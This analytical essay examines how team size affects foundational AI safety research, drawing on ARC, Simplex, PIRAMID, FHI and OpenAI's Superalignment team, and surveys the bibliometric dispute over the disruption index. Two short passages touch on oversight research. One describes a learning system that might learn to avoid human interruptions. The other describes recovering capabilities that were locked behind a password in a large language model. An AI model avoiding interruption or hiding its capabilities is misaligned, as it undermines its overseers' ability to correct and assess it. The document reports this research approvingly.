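These numbers miss some contributors. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives a range of one to ten full-time equivalents for the agenda. An outsider can't be much more precise, because interns and visitors do part of the work.

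A lack of money doesn't seem to have kept ARC's theory team small. According to Intellispect, a database of charity filings, ARC took in $4.5 million in 2022 and spent $1.4 million. It had eight employees then, because it had also started a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That team became a separate organisation, METR, whose 2024 revenue was $13.6 million according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. ARC's assets halved that year to $3.7 million, according to Grantable, after it paid out a grant of $4.5 million. The testing work therefore grew into a much larger organisation than the theory work.

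The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a careful but slow way of finding people for an unusual job, which probably limited its growth more. In 2023 it expected about half of its visiting researchers to join permanently, and team members working on their own problems checked in with an adviser about twice a week. In November 2026 it was still looking mainly for visitors, usually for ten weeks, and set a significantly higher bar for anyone who wanted a permanent job straight away.

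Christiano left to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Hilton ran ARC while he was away. Neyman wrote at the end of 2025 that conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest he had seen since he first interned at ARC in 2022. He attributed most of it to the more specific goal. Previously the team had wanted good estimates of mathematical quantities but had no benchmark for judging whether a method was good enough, and it now had sampling as that benchmark. Neyman is judging his own team's work, but the results that followed support his assessment.

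### Beating sampling on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied a simple kind of neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer holds n numbers. The network multiplies them by an n × n table of weights and passes each result through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the task was to estimate the network's average output over random inputs.

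The output has a variance of about 1, so averaging N sampling runs gives a squared error of about 1/N. A squared error of ε² therefore takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run needs about n² multiplications per layer, so for a fixed number of layers the total number of multiplications grows as n²/ε².

ARC's algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and, without running the network, approximates the distribution of the numbers in each layer in turn until it reaches the output. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and all the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. In a wide random network those departures are small, so the algorithm can ignore all but the first few orders. To reach a squared error of about 1/n^K, it needs cumulants up to roughly order K.

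Wu and colleagues proved that the amount of arithmetic their best version needs grows as n/ε², which is n times less than for sampling, if the target error is small enough and the functions between layers are polynomials. They also tested it on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, using the more common function that replaces negatives with zero. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent, with about as much arithmetic as N samples would take. That many samples would usually include no such event.

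The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) has six authors, five of whom were ARC's entire full-time research staff in September 2026. The basic idea dates from 2022, but the paper reports that the team found the details that made it accurate only after setting out to beat sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) applies a related method to products of random quantities. The method alternates between doing one step of the calculation exactly and simplifying the result, which keeps the calculation manageable.

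ARC acknowledges that the MLP result is limited. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised it for real hardware, and it works less well on deep networks. Most importantly, it relies on the weights being random. Training can make some of the higher-order departures important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

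### The model with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center has also tried to explain very small trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). The largest model the team believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. It failed to understand the next one it studied closely, which has 432.

The 432-parameter model takes ten numbers in sequence and identifies which is the second largest. It has 16 internal neurons and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers worked out that one neuron stores the largest number seen up to the previous step, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others store the maximum with one number left out. This makes sense because when the largest number is left out, the maximum falls to the second largest. The researchers used this idea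 to build a network by hand. It uses 22 neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maximums and was right 99 per cent of the time.

But they could explain only 5 of the trained model's 16 neurons in this way. Most of the others had denser connections, and the small errors in the explanation built up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this model's accuracy as well as sampling does. Hilton later called six months of progress on the models fairly marginal, not counting ARC's more general research.

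ARC had similar trouble with language models. Hilton reported tests on transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) with one to four layers in a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI summarised as *Low probability estimation*. ARC's methods, which use the model's internals, did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated sampling methods. The team then went back to theory on simpler networks.

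Headcount seems unlikely to be the main obstacle to progress on the 432-parameter model, since the whole model fits on a page and ARC has published it for anyone to study. A larger team might well have tried more approaches, though.

### Where ARC could use more people

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its work on estimators "extremely parallelizable" in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), his personal account of the agenda. One academic could extend the MLP result to transformers while another worked on a problem from condensed matter physics, and ARC would learn something from each. ARC put this into practice by opening the random MLP problem to outsiders through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026), which brings in extra effort without adding staff.

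Winer is much less confident about giving the rest of the work to outsiders. To use an estimator on a trained model, researchers have to find the structure that training added and describe it in a form the estimator can use. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Handling real data, such as what people type into a chatbot, has become a set of definite technical questions, but they require too much background to give to outsiders yet. ARC has also spent little time on what the system should be aligned to. Winer considers this the most neglected part, because it takes someone who understands both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem, and few people do. The plan also involves recognising when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which nobody has managed to state as a mathematical conjecture.

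A small staff does seem to have limited ARC's progress. Its plan has several components that need to fit together, and nearly all its recent published results are about one of them. But ten more mathematicians would mostly have strengthened the component that was already doing best.

Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and announced in *Returning to ARC* that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the next few months. He wanted a chief of staff and an automation lead who would help AI systems take over more of ARC's technical work. By November ARC was only tentatively accepting expressions of interest from automation engineers and had no timetable for hiring any. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding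 out within 6 to 12 months. Few theory groups have given outsiders a timeframe for checking their progress. In the comments he acknowledged that ARC could not yet succeed even for the simplest networks.

### Simplex and PIRAMID

Simplex, which the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers founded in 2024, started from an existing theory. Physicists in a field called computational mechanics had worked out what an ideal observer should believe about a hidden process after seeing part of its output. If the process has three hidden states, the observer's beliefs are three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can plot them as a point in a triangle. The point moves as the observer sees more output, and for some processes the points it reaches form a fractal.

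In 2024 Shai, Riechers and three co-authors trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from such a process. They found a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle that reproduced the fractal. The network had learned to track the hidden state of its source, even though its training only rewarded correct predictions. Five people were enough because others had spent decades on the theory and the experiment needed only a tiny model. It is still unclear how much of this structure researchers can find in large language models, whose training data do not come from a simple process.

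PIRAMID, another small group, also borrows from statistical physics. One of its projects uses the empirical neural tangent kernel, which records how far a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. The researchers looked for the main patterns in the kernel of networks trained on modular addition (adding on a clock face). The strongest patterns matched the wave-like features that earlier researchers had found these networks using. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions of the same size.

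This is a good check on the method, since the answer was known beforehand. PIRAMID has also tested a related method on larger models. With fewer than 64 prompts, it recovered 85 per cent of the performance that researchers had locked behind a password in a 70-billion-parameter language model. In a 2026 progress report, the group said it had been a small team and had spent much of the past year building behind the scenes. It planned to expand, with targets for the next 6 to 12 months. Groups this small commonly find that setting up the organisation and doing the research compete for time, because the same few people do both.

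### An institute inside a university

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a much broader remit than ARC. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in Oxford in 2005 with a small part of a large donation from the entrepreneur James Martin. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the money was enough to fund a few people for three years. Bostrom looked for people who could work across several disciplines, because the team would be small and its subject had no established methods. One early recruit was Anders Sandberg, who later wrote the institute's history.

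FHI became best known for work on existential risk and for Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience. It also did some foundational research on AI safety. In 2016 FHI's Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied systems that learn by trial and error while people occasionally interrupt them. Such a system might learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its rewards. Armstrong and Orseau defined what it means for interruptions not to affect what the system finally learns. They showed that one standard learning method already has this property and another needs only a small change to have it. As with MIRI's theorems, very few people did the work, and one of them was from another institution.

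The institute grew a lot in the late 2010s. In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised it up to £13.3 million, and the institute started a programme for early-career research scholars. Its AI governance group became large enough to leave and form a separate organisation in 2021.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's account of what went wrong at the institute (FHI), though Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI had been flexible and informal, but it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which made decisions slowly and by fixed rules. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

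Sandberg blames FHI as well as the faculty, because it put too little effort into its relations with the rest of the university and several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages. He also thinks FHI should have changed its management earlier, because an informal structure that suits a handful of people rarely keeps working as a group grows. This management problem is the clearest case in FHI's record of size itself causing trouble.

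The faculty may have had reasons that Sandberg's account leaves out. In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s caused a public controversy. This may have influenced the decision on contracts, but it can't have caused the freeze, which had started more than two years before.

### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike said that summer that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. That is about the size of MIRI's research staff in 2020, but the OpenAI team had far more computing power and better access to some of the world's most capable models.

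The team also took a mostly empirical approach. It wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. People would eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the team looked for a way to study that problem early.

In December 2023 Collin Burns and eleven colleagues published an experiment in which a weak model played the part of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, let it label new examples, imperfectly, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. To score the result, they measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one recovered:

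(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

For example, if the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 90 per cent when trained on correct answers and 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, provided the training also favoured GPT-4's own confident answers. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. The experiment also differs from the real problem, because a future system might imitate its supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's.

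This was a substantial result for a five-month-old team, and a theory group without access to GPT-4 could not have produced it. The team also gave $10 million in grants to outside researchers, partly with money from former Google CEO Eric Schmidt.

OpenAI dismissed two of the team's researchers in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which one of them disputed. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind", had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and had found it increasingly hard to do crucial research. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups less than a year into a four-year plan. Some of the team's research came out afterwards,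 including a study that extracted millions of features from GPT-4's internal activity, and Leike went on to lead similar work at Anthropic.

### Would a different size have saved them?

A team of five in the same Oxford faculty would have been subject to the same freeze, but so small a team might not have provoked one. Every extra researcher at FHI meant another contract for the faculty to process, and often another grant, so growth made the institute more dependent on an administration it was already on poor terms with. FHI's size and its host therefore can't be treated as separate causes. The institute might have grown safely as an independent charity, or lasted longer at Oxford if it had stayed small.

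Superalignment's difficulty was that its research needed computing power that OpenAI also wanted for its products. OpenAI had promised to supply it, but had to honour that promise again each time the team asked. More researchers would have made this worse by increasing the demand. A few theorists with laptops would have needed much less from the company, though they could not have run the same experiments.

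The effect of losing leaders varied between groups. ARC's founder left for about two years, and the team had some of its best results around that time. It had an experienced researcher ready to take over, and it was an independent nonprofit with its own board, so no parent organisation could move its staff elsewhere. Superalignment lost both its leaders within days, and it was part of a company that could dissolve the team at once. MIRI's agent foundations team had similarly depended on two leaders.

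ARC's slow years seem to have been more a problem of direction than of size. It spent about three years without a good test of its methods, and adding people would probably have produced more methods that nobody could rank. A larger team might have thought of the sampling benchmark sooner, but we can't tell from one case.

The comparison probably makes small groups look more successful than they are. FHI and Superalignment were prominent enough for their failures to be well documented, but a group of three theorists that runs out of money after a year seldom publishes a final report.

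## Do small and large research teams make different kinds of discovery?

The theory groups described so far are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show the effect of size alone. Databases of published papers cover millions of teams but record little about how each one worked. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, used such databases to argue that small teams more often open new lines of research and large teams more often extend existing ones. Other researchers have disputed the finding, most recently in October 2026.

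### How the disruption index works

Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used an index that Funk and Owen-Smith had designed for patents. If a paper displaces the work it drew on, later authors can cite it alone. If it extends that work, they will usually cite the earlier sources too. The disruption index is

D = (ni − nj) / (ni + nj + nk)

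where the three counts are:

- ni: later works that cite the paper but none of its references
- nj: later works that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
- nk: later works that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

D runs from −1, for a paper that purely develops earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it. Suppose 30 later works cite the paper but not its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references. Then D = (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. Most papers score very close to zero, so a score of 0.2 would put this one in roughly the top 2 per cent.

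Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations show the difference. In 1987 Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed a model of how avalanches of all sizes can arise in a system such as a sandpile. Most authors who cite their paper do not cite its sources, so it scores 0.86. In 1995 Davis and colleagues produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted seventy years earlier. Authors who cite that paper almost always cite Bose, Einstein or other predecessors as well, so it scores −0.58. Wolfgang Ketterle won a Nobel Prize for this work, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

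To check their disruption score, Wu, Wang and Evans asked 20 scholars to nominate disruptive and developing papers in their own fields. The papers nominated as disruptive scored 0.215 on average, and those nominated as developing scored −0.011.

### Small teams and older ideas

As teams grew from one person to 50, their work became less disruptive, falling by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Solo authors had 8.6 per cent of their papers among the most disruptive 5 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for teams of ten. Both figures would be 5 per cent if team size made no difference. But teams of ten were 50 per cent more likely than average to write one of the most cited papers.

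Small teams might produce more disruptive papers because unconventional people prefer to work in them. Wu, Wang and Evans tested this by comparing papers by the same author, for 38 million authors. Disruptiveness still declined as teams grew, and they concluded that most of the decline occurs as people move between smaller and larger teams. This comparison removes lasting differences in talent or temperament, but not differences between projects. For example, a physicist might write speculative papers alone and join a large group to make measurements. Her solo papers would then be more disruptive even if team size had no effect on either kind of work.

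Most of the relationship between team size and disruption remained when the study accounted for the difference between theory and experiment. It used the number of figures to separate the two, because theoretical papers tend to have fewer. Theory is not inherently disruptive either, since the word "theory" was more common in the titles of developing papers than in those of disruptive ones.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work than large teams did. Of papers by solo authors, 7.2 per cent had reference lists among the oldest 5 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent of papers by teams of ten. Small teams' papers also took longer to gain recognition. MIRI's early work on logical uncertainty, which has roots in the 1950s and 1960s, fits this description well. A funder who counts citations after three years will tend to undervalue such work.

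Wu, Wang and Evans suggest that large teams avoid risky projects because they need a steady flow of money and success. But small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones. The grants may have discouraged risk, either because reviewers prefer safe proposals or because a team that has to account for the money sticks to its plan.

The pattern held in about 90 per cent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the database contained only journal articles. The original evidence is therefore weakest for computer science, the discipline closest to AI safety.

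### More citations for larger teams

Larger teams tend to get more citations. In 2007 Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, and found that teams got more citations than solo authors in every broad area of research. In science and engineering, a team's paper had on average 1.7 times as many citations as a solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Removing self-citations reduced this average ratio by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the 1950s solo authors were more likely than teams to write the most cited papers, but by 2000 a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

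Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2014), in *Team size matters*, found the same advantage as far back as 1900. They also found diminishing returns, with a larger team now needed to gain the same extra attention. These findings are consistent with the disruption results because a citation count measures how much attention a paper gets, while D depends on whether the papers that cite it also cite its references.

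For an organisation with a fixed number of researchers, citations per author may matter more than citations per paper. *Collaboration Effect by Co-Authorship on Academic Citation and Social Attention of Research* (2022) reports both for mathematics:

| Authors | Share of papers | Citations per paper | Citations per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 29.6% | 6.00 | 3.00 |
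| 3 | 24.3% | 7.91 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 13.6% | 9.87 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 6.1% | 11.42 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 3.0% | 10.69 | 1.78 |

On these averages, five solo papers would collect about 17 citations in total, and one paper by five authors would collect about 11. But the comparison is fair only if each author spends as much time on a joint paper as on a solo one, and contributing a single lemma to a colleague's proof may take only an afternoon.

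### Specialists who need each other

Teams might also grow because the work requires it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Jones (2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying longer and specialising. Specialists can do less alone, so research depends more on teamwork.

Mathematics provided a good test of this idea because it needs no expensive laboratories. When the Soviet Union collapsed, much Soviet mathematics that had been hidden from the West became available there. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) compared subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong with those where they had been weak. After 1990, teams grew more in the first group, and authors there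 also cited more of the earlier Soviet work. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect in countries outside the United States.

Foundational AI safety draws on logic, probability, decision theory and machine learning, so the same argument should apply to it. In 2015, for example, MIRI wanted a type theorist. The argument supports adding a person who knows something the others do not, but gives little reason to add a second person with the same training.

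### Long reference lists and missing references

Much of the criticism of D concerns the length of reference lists. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, rewrite the formula as

D = [(ni − nj) / (ni + nj)] ÷ [1 + nk / (ni + nj)]

In the earlier example, the first part is 20/40 = 0.5 and the second is 1 + 60/40 = 2.5, so dividing the first by the second again gives 0.2. Now suppose the paper had also cited one famous article, and 300 more later works cite that article but not the paper. Then nk rises from 60 to 360, and D falls to 20/400 = 0.05, a quarter of its earlier value, even though nobody has changed their view of the paper.

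Reference lists have grown much longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen and his co-authors call the resulting growth in citations "citation inflation". Teams also grew over those decades, so D and team size could appear related only because both changed over time. Wu, Wang and Evans had controlled for publication year, but Petersen's group objected that they had not controlled for the number of references and citations.

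Petersen and colleagues used the journal *PNAS* as a natural experiment, because from 2011 it also published longer articles online as PNAS Plus. The two kinds of article had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the longer ones had 39 per cent more references. Their D scores were closer to zero, and the extra references explained the whole gap. The team then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. After they controlled for references and citations, D rose slightly with team size from three authors upwards. The difference between 2 authors and 25 was only 0.09 of a standard deviation, which the researchers regard as noise.

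Missing data cause a different problem. If a database lacks a paper's references, no later paper is recorded as citing them, so nj and nk are both zero and D is automatically 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) argues that such records explain a decline in disruptiveness that Park and colleagues reported in 2023. The faulty records are mostly for old papers, which tend to have few authors, so the missing references could also exaggerate the advantage of small teams.

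Park's group replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline was still substantial after they removed all works without references from the dataset Holst's group had recommended. They noted that these works included Dr Seuss and Curious George books. This dispute is about change over time and does not settle the question of team size. But later studies of team size have responded to the problem, usually by excluding papers with fewer than five or ten references.

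### How large is the effect?

Petersen's group counted only citations from the first five years after publication. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argued that five years was too short for small teams, whose work often takes a decade or more to be recognised. Wu was also the first author of the 2019 study. When Lin, Li and Wu repeated the critics' analysis, they found the same positive effect of team size with a five-year window, but a negative effect with windows of ten years or more. The effect also reversed when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over both five and twenty years, so a change in the sample cannot explain the reversal.

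Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, compared the methods more systematically. They varied the choices on which the two sides differed, such as the length of the window and the controls, added four alternative versions of the index, and ran all 320 combinations on one dataset of 108,322 papers. On the same data, Wu's method gave a negative effect and Petersen's a small positive one. Of the 320 results, 222 were negative and statistically significant, and 38 were positive and significant.

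They then discarded the combinations they considered hard to defend, which were those that did not compare authors with themselves, did not control for citation counts, or used a five-year window. Of the remaining 60, 58 gave a significant negative effect and none gave a significant positive one. Smaller teams did score higher, but the average effect was tiny. Going from two authors to seven lowered D by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was 30 per cent of a standard deviation, six times as large. D therefore depended far more on who wrote the paper than on the number of authors, which fits Garrabrant's role in MIRI's best-known result.

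Leibel and Bornmann could not decide whether to control for the number of references, so they ran the analysis both ways. If long reference lists merely distort the index, researchers should control for them. But a paper with a new idea may have a short list because it has few predecessors. The physicist Jorge Hirsch cited only six works when he proposed the h-index, a measure of a scientist's output that started a literature of its own. If small teams have more ideas of this kind, controlling for references removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

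Their sample also limits what the result means for theory. They kept only papers whose references were all in the database, and 81 per cent of those papers were in biology or medicine.

### The dispute of October 2026

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, claim that correcting the measurement reverses the small-team advantage. Using about 47 million publications, they first reproduced the original decline in D. Then they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those in solo-authored papers. When they recalculated D, it rose with team size. They describe this as a test of the index rather than evidence of cause, because deleting references also changes which predecessors a paper has.

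They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which applies the old formula to one reference at a time and averages the results, so that a long reference list no longer produces a large nk. To test it, they collected 1,469 papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, for example with Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards. The recognised paper had a higher 1D score than a randomly paired ordinary paper 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the award, compared with 26 to 79 per cent for D. Average 1D rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

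Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They returned to the Bose–Einstein paper by Davis and colleagues, which followed another team's success with a different element earlier in 1995. The paper scores −0.59 when compared with that team's paper alone, as one would expect of a follow-up, but 0.96 when compared with a little-known paper on an older kind of atom trap. Its reference list contains several papers like the latter, so its 1D is 0.61 even though its D is −0.55. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had a negative D, and all but one of those had a positive 1D.

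A famous paper will usually get a high 1D because most reference lists contain many little-cited works. If 1,000 later works cite a paper and one of its references has only 100 citations in total, at most 100 works can cite both, so at least 900 cite the paper without that reference. The score for this reference must then be at least (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8, whatever the paper contributed.

This weakens the evidence from prizes, because prize-winning papers tend to be famous. It may also explain part of the rise with team size, since larger teams collect more citations. Lin, Yang and Wu showed that D itself performs better on Nobel papers when one ignores whether its score is positive or negative. An index can therefore do well on this test by finding important papers, even if it can't distinguish the two kinds of importance.

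Their reply, however, doesn't show that small teams are more likely to write highly disruptive papers, which is the claim that matters most for foundational research. They compared papers with the same number of references and found that teams, especially those of ten or more, were more likely than solo authors to write papers among the 5 per cent with the lowest D. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing work. The two groups also disagree about how D changes as reference lists grow. Huang and Xie find that it falls steeply, while Lin, Yang and Wu find no consistent trend among papers with the same team size. Both groups used the OpenAlex database but selected different papers from it.

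Studies also disagree about whether Nobel-winning papers tend to come from small teams. Wu, Wang and Evans found in 2019 that the prize went disproportionately to papers by small, disruptive teams. Huang and Xie report an average of 6.45 authors for Nobel papers and 2.22 for comparable ones. A few papers with very long author lists can raise an average considerably, so the two findings could both be right.

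The claim that large teams do more work that develops existing ideas has held up better than the claim that small teams do more disruptive work. Any advantage small teams have in starting new directions is probably slight on average, and a funder should give it much less weight than the quality of the people and the idea.

### Large fields change more slowly

A field can grow even if all its teams stay small. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the most cited papers become harder to displace when a field publishes more each year. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. The ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers also changed less from one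 year to the next in larger fields. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

Disruption fell as well:

| Papers in the field that year | Share with D above zero | Share among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers judge each one by its relation to work they already know, so authors present their ideas as additions to famous papers. They also suggest that when many new ideas appear quickly, they interfere with one another, and each is less likely to spread through the whole field. Papers that eventually joined the most cited 0.1 per cent typically took nine years to get there in small fields but less than a year in the largest, which suggests that papers in the largest fields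 either succeed at once or not at all.

The disruption figures depend on D and share its weaknesses. The evidence for slower turnover is stronger because it comes from citation shares and rankings, which do not depend on D. Fields also age as they grow, and an older field may have settled on its main ideas for good reasons. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond that of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

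Evidence from mathematics also suggests that a field can be slow to benefit from more people. Borjas and Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians began arriving in the United States in 1992, American mathematicians whose work overlapped with theirs became less productive, more often stopped publishing, and were less likely to write a major paper. The newcomers made up for the lost output, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. Although new Soviet ideas had encouraged collaboration, the arriving mathematicians seem to have competed with Americans for a limited number of opportunities.

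With perhaps two dozen full-time theorists, foundational AI safety is far smaller than the fields in which Chu and Evans found stagnation, and it would still be small if it grew tenfold. But its theorists also want machine learning researchers to read their work, and that field is enormous. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted about 4,500 papers in 2024, up from fewer than 100 in 1987. Twenty specialists may read a new theory of agency carefully, and it may still go unnoticed in the larger field.

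### Mathematics, computing and AI

Studies limited to the disciplines closest to foundational safety research mostly count authors and citations, and their results in mathematics do not entirely agree. *Analysis on MathSciNet database* (2019) examined 3,907 papers from 2009 with at least one author in Japan. About 39 per cent had a single author, and the number of authors seemed to have only a limited effect on citations. In the table above, which draws on a much larger sample, citations per paper rise with each added author up to five.

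Mathematicians collaborate more than they used to, but most still have few co-authors. The share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent between the 1950s and 2000. Among 199 mathematicians in *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics* (2026) who first published in 2000 or later, about 60 per cent had three co-authors or fewer. ARC's six-author paper on random networks would count as a large collaboration by this standard.

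*The Demise of Single-Authored Publications in Computer Science* (2020) found no steady relationship between the number of authors and citations. Papers with more than seven authors were cited relatively often, possibly because they came from larger projects.

AI teams have been growing quickly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports an average of 2.5 authors per paper in 2000–2004 and 4.5 in 2020–2024. In the preprints studied by *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), academic papers averaged 4.7 authors in 2025 and industry papers averaged more than 7.7. Reference lists at NeurIPS also grew, from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022. D is least reliable under these conditions, so a simple comparison of small and large AI teams would be hard to trust.

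AI tools may also reduce the number of people a paper needs. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) found that papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had fewer authors. In one matched sample, they averaged 5.81 authors, compared with 6.07 for the comparison papers. The difference is small, and it may arise because small teams have more reason to use the tools.

### From author lists to organisations

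These studies count authors rather than employees, so MIRI's theorists would appear as small teams even when MIRI was at its largest. Whether the findings apply to a whole organisation depends on why small teams differ. One possible reason is that fewer people have to agree on each idea, in which case a large institute can get the same benefit by letting its researchers work in twos and threes. Another is that large groups need regular successes to pay their staff, in which case even a solo author at a large institute may feel pressure to choose topics that are likely to succeed. The finding about government grants weakly favours the second explanation.

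The databases also leave out unpublished work, such as MIRI's private research and projects abandoned before anyone wrote them up. Wu, Wang and Evans could calculate disruption scores only for papers with citations, and about a third of the papers in their database had none. They write that the contributions of small teams succeed further into the future, "if at all".

This makes it difficult to turn the results into advice on staffing. Suppose an organisation has ten researchers and can form one team or five pairs. It needs to know how many useful ideas each arrangement would produce per year on average, counting the years in which a pair produces nothing. A figure such as 8.6 per cent for solo authors is the chance that a paper is highly disruptive, among papers that were finished, published and cited. If pairs abandon far more projects than large teams do, a larger share of their published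 papers could be highly disruptive even though they produce fewer new ideas per person.

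## How large were the groups that made major theoretical advances?

Author lists leave out colleagues who shape an idea without co-authoring the paper. National research assessments come closer to measuring whole groups. In Britain, expert panels periodically grade the research each university submits in a subject, and the results record how many researchers it entered. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) used the 2008 results to work out how quality depends on group size.

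### Critical mass as a calculation

Funding bodies often use "critical mass" to mean a minimum size below which a group can't do good research. The statistical physicists Kenna and Berche gave the term a more exact meaning.

Take a group of N people with an average individual strength of a. If they had no effect on one another, their total strength would be aN, and quality per head would be a at any size. Kenna and Berche add a benefit b for each pair of colleagues who work with or talk to each other. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the total strength is

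S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

Dividing by N gives a quality per head of a + b(N − 1)/2, which rises linearly with group size. But nobody can keep up with an unlimited number of colleagues, so above some limit the group splits into subgroups and quality rises more slowly or levels off.

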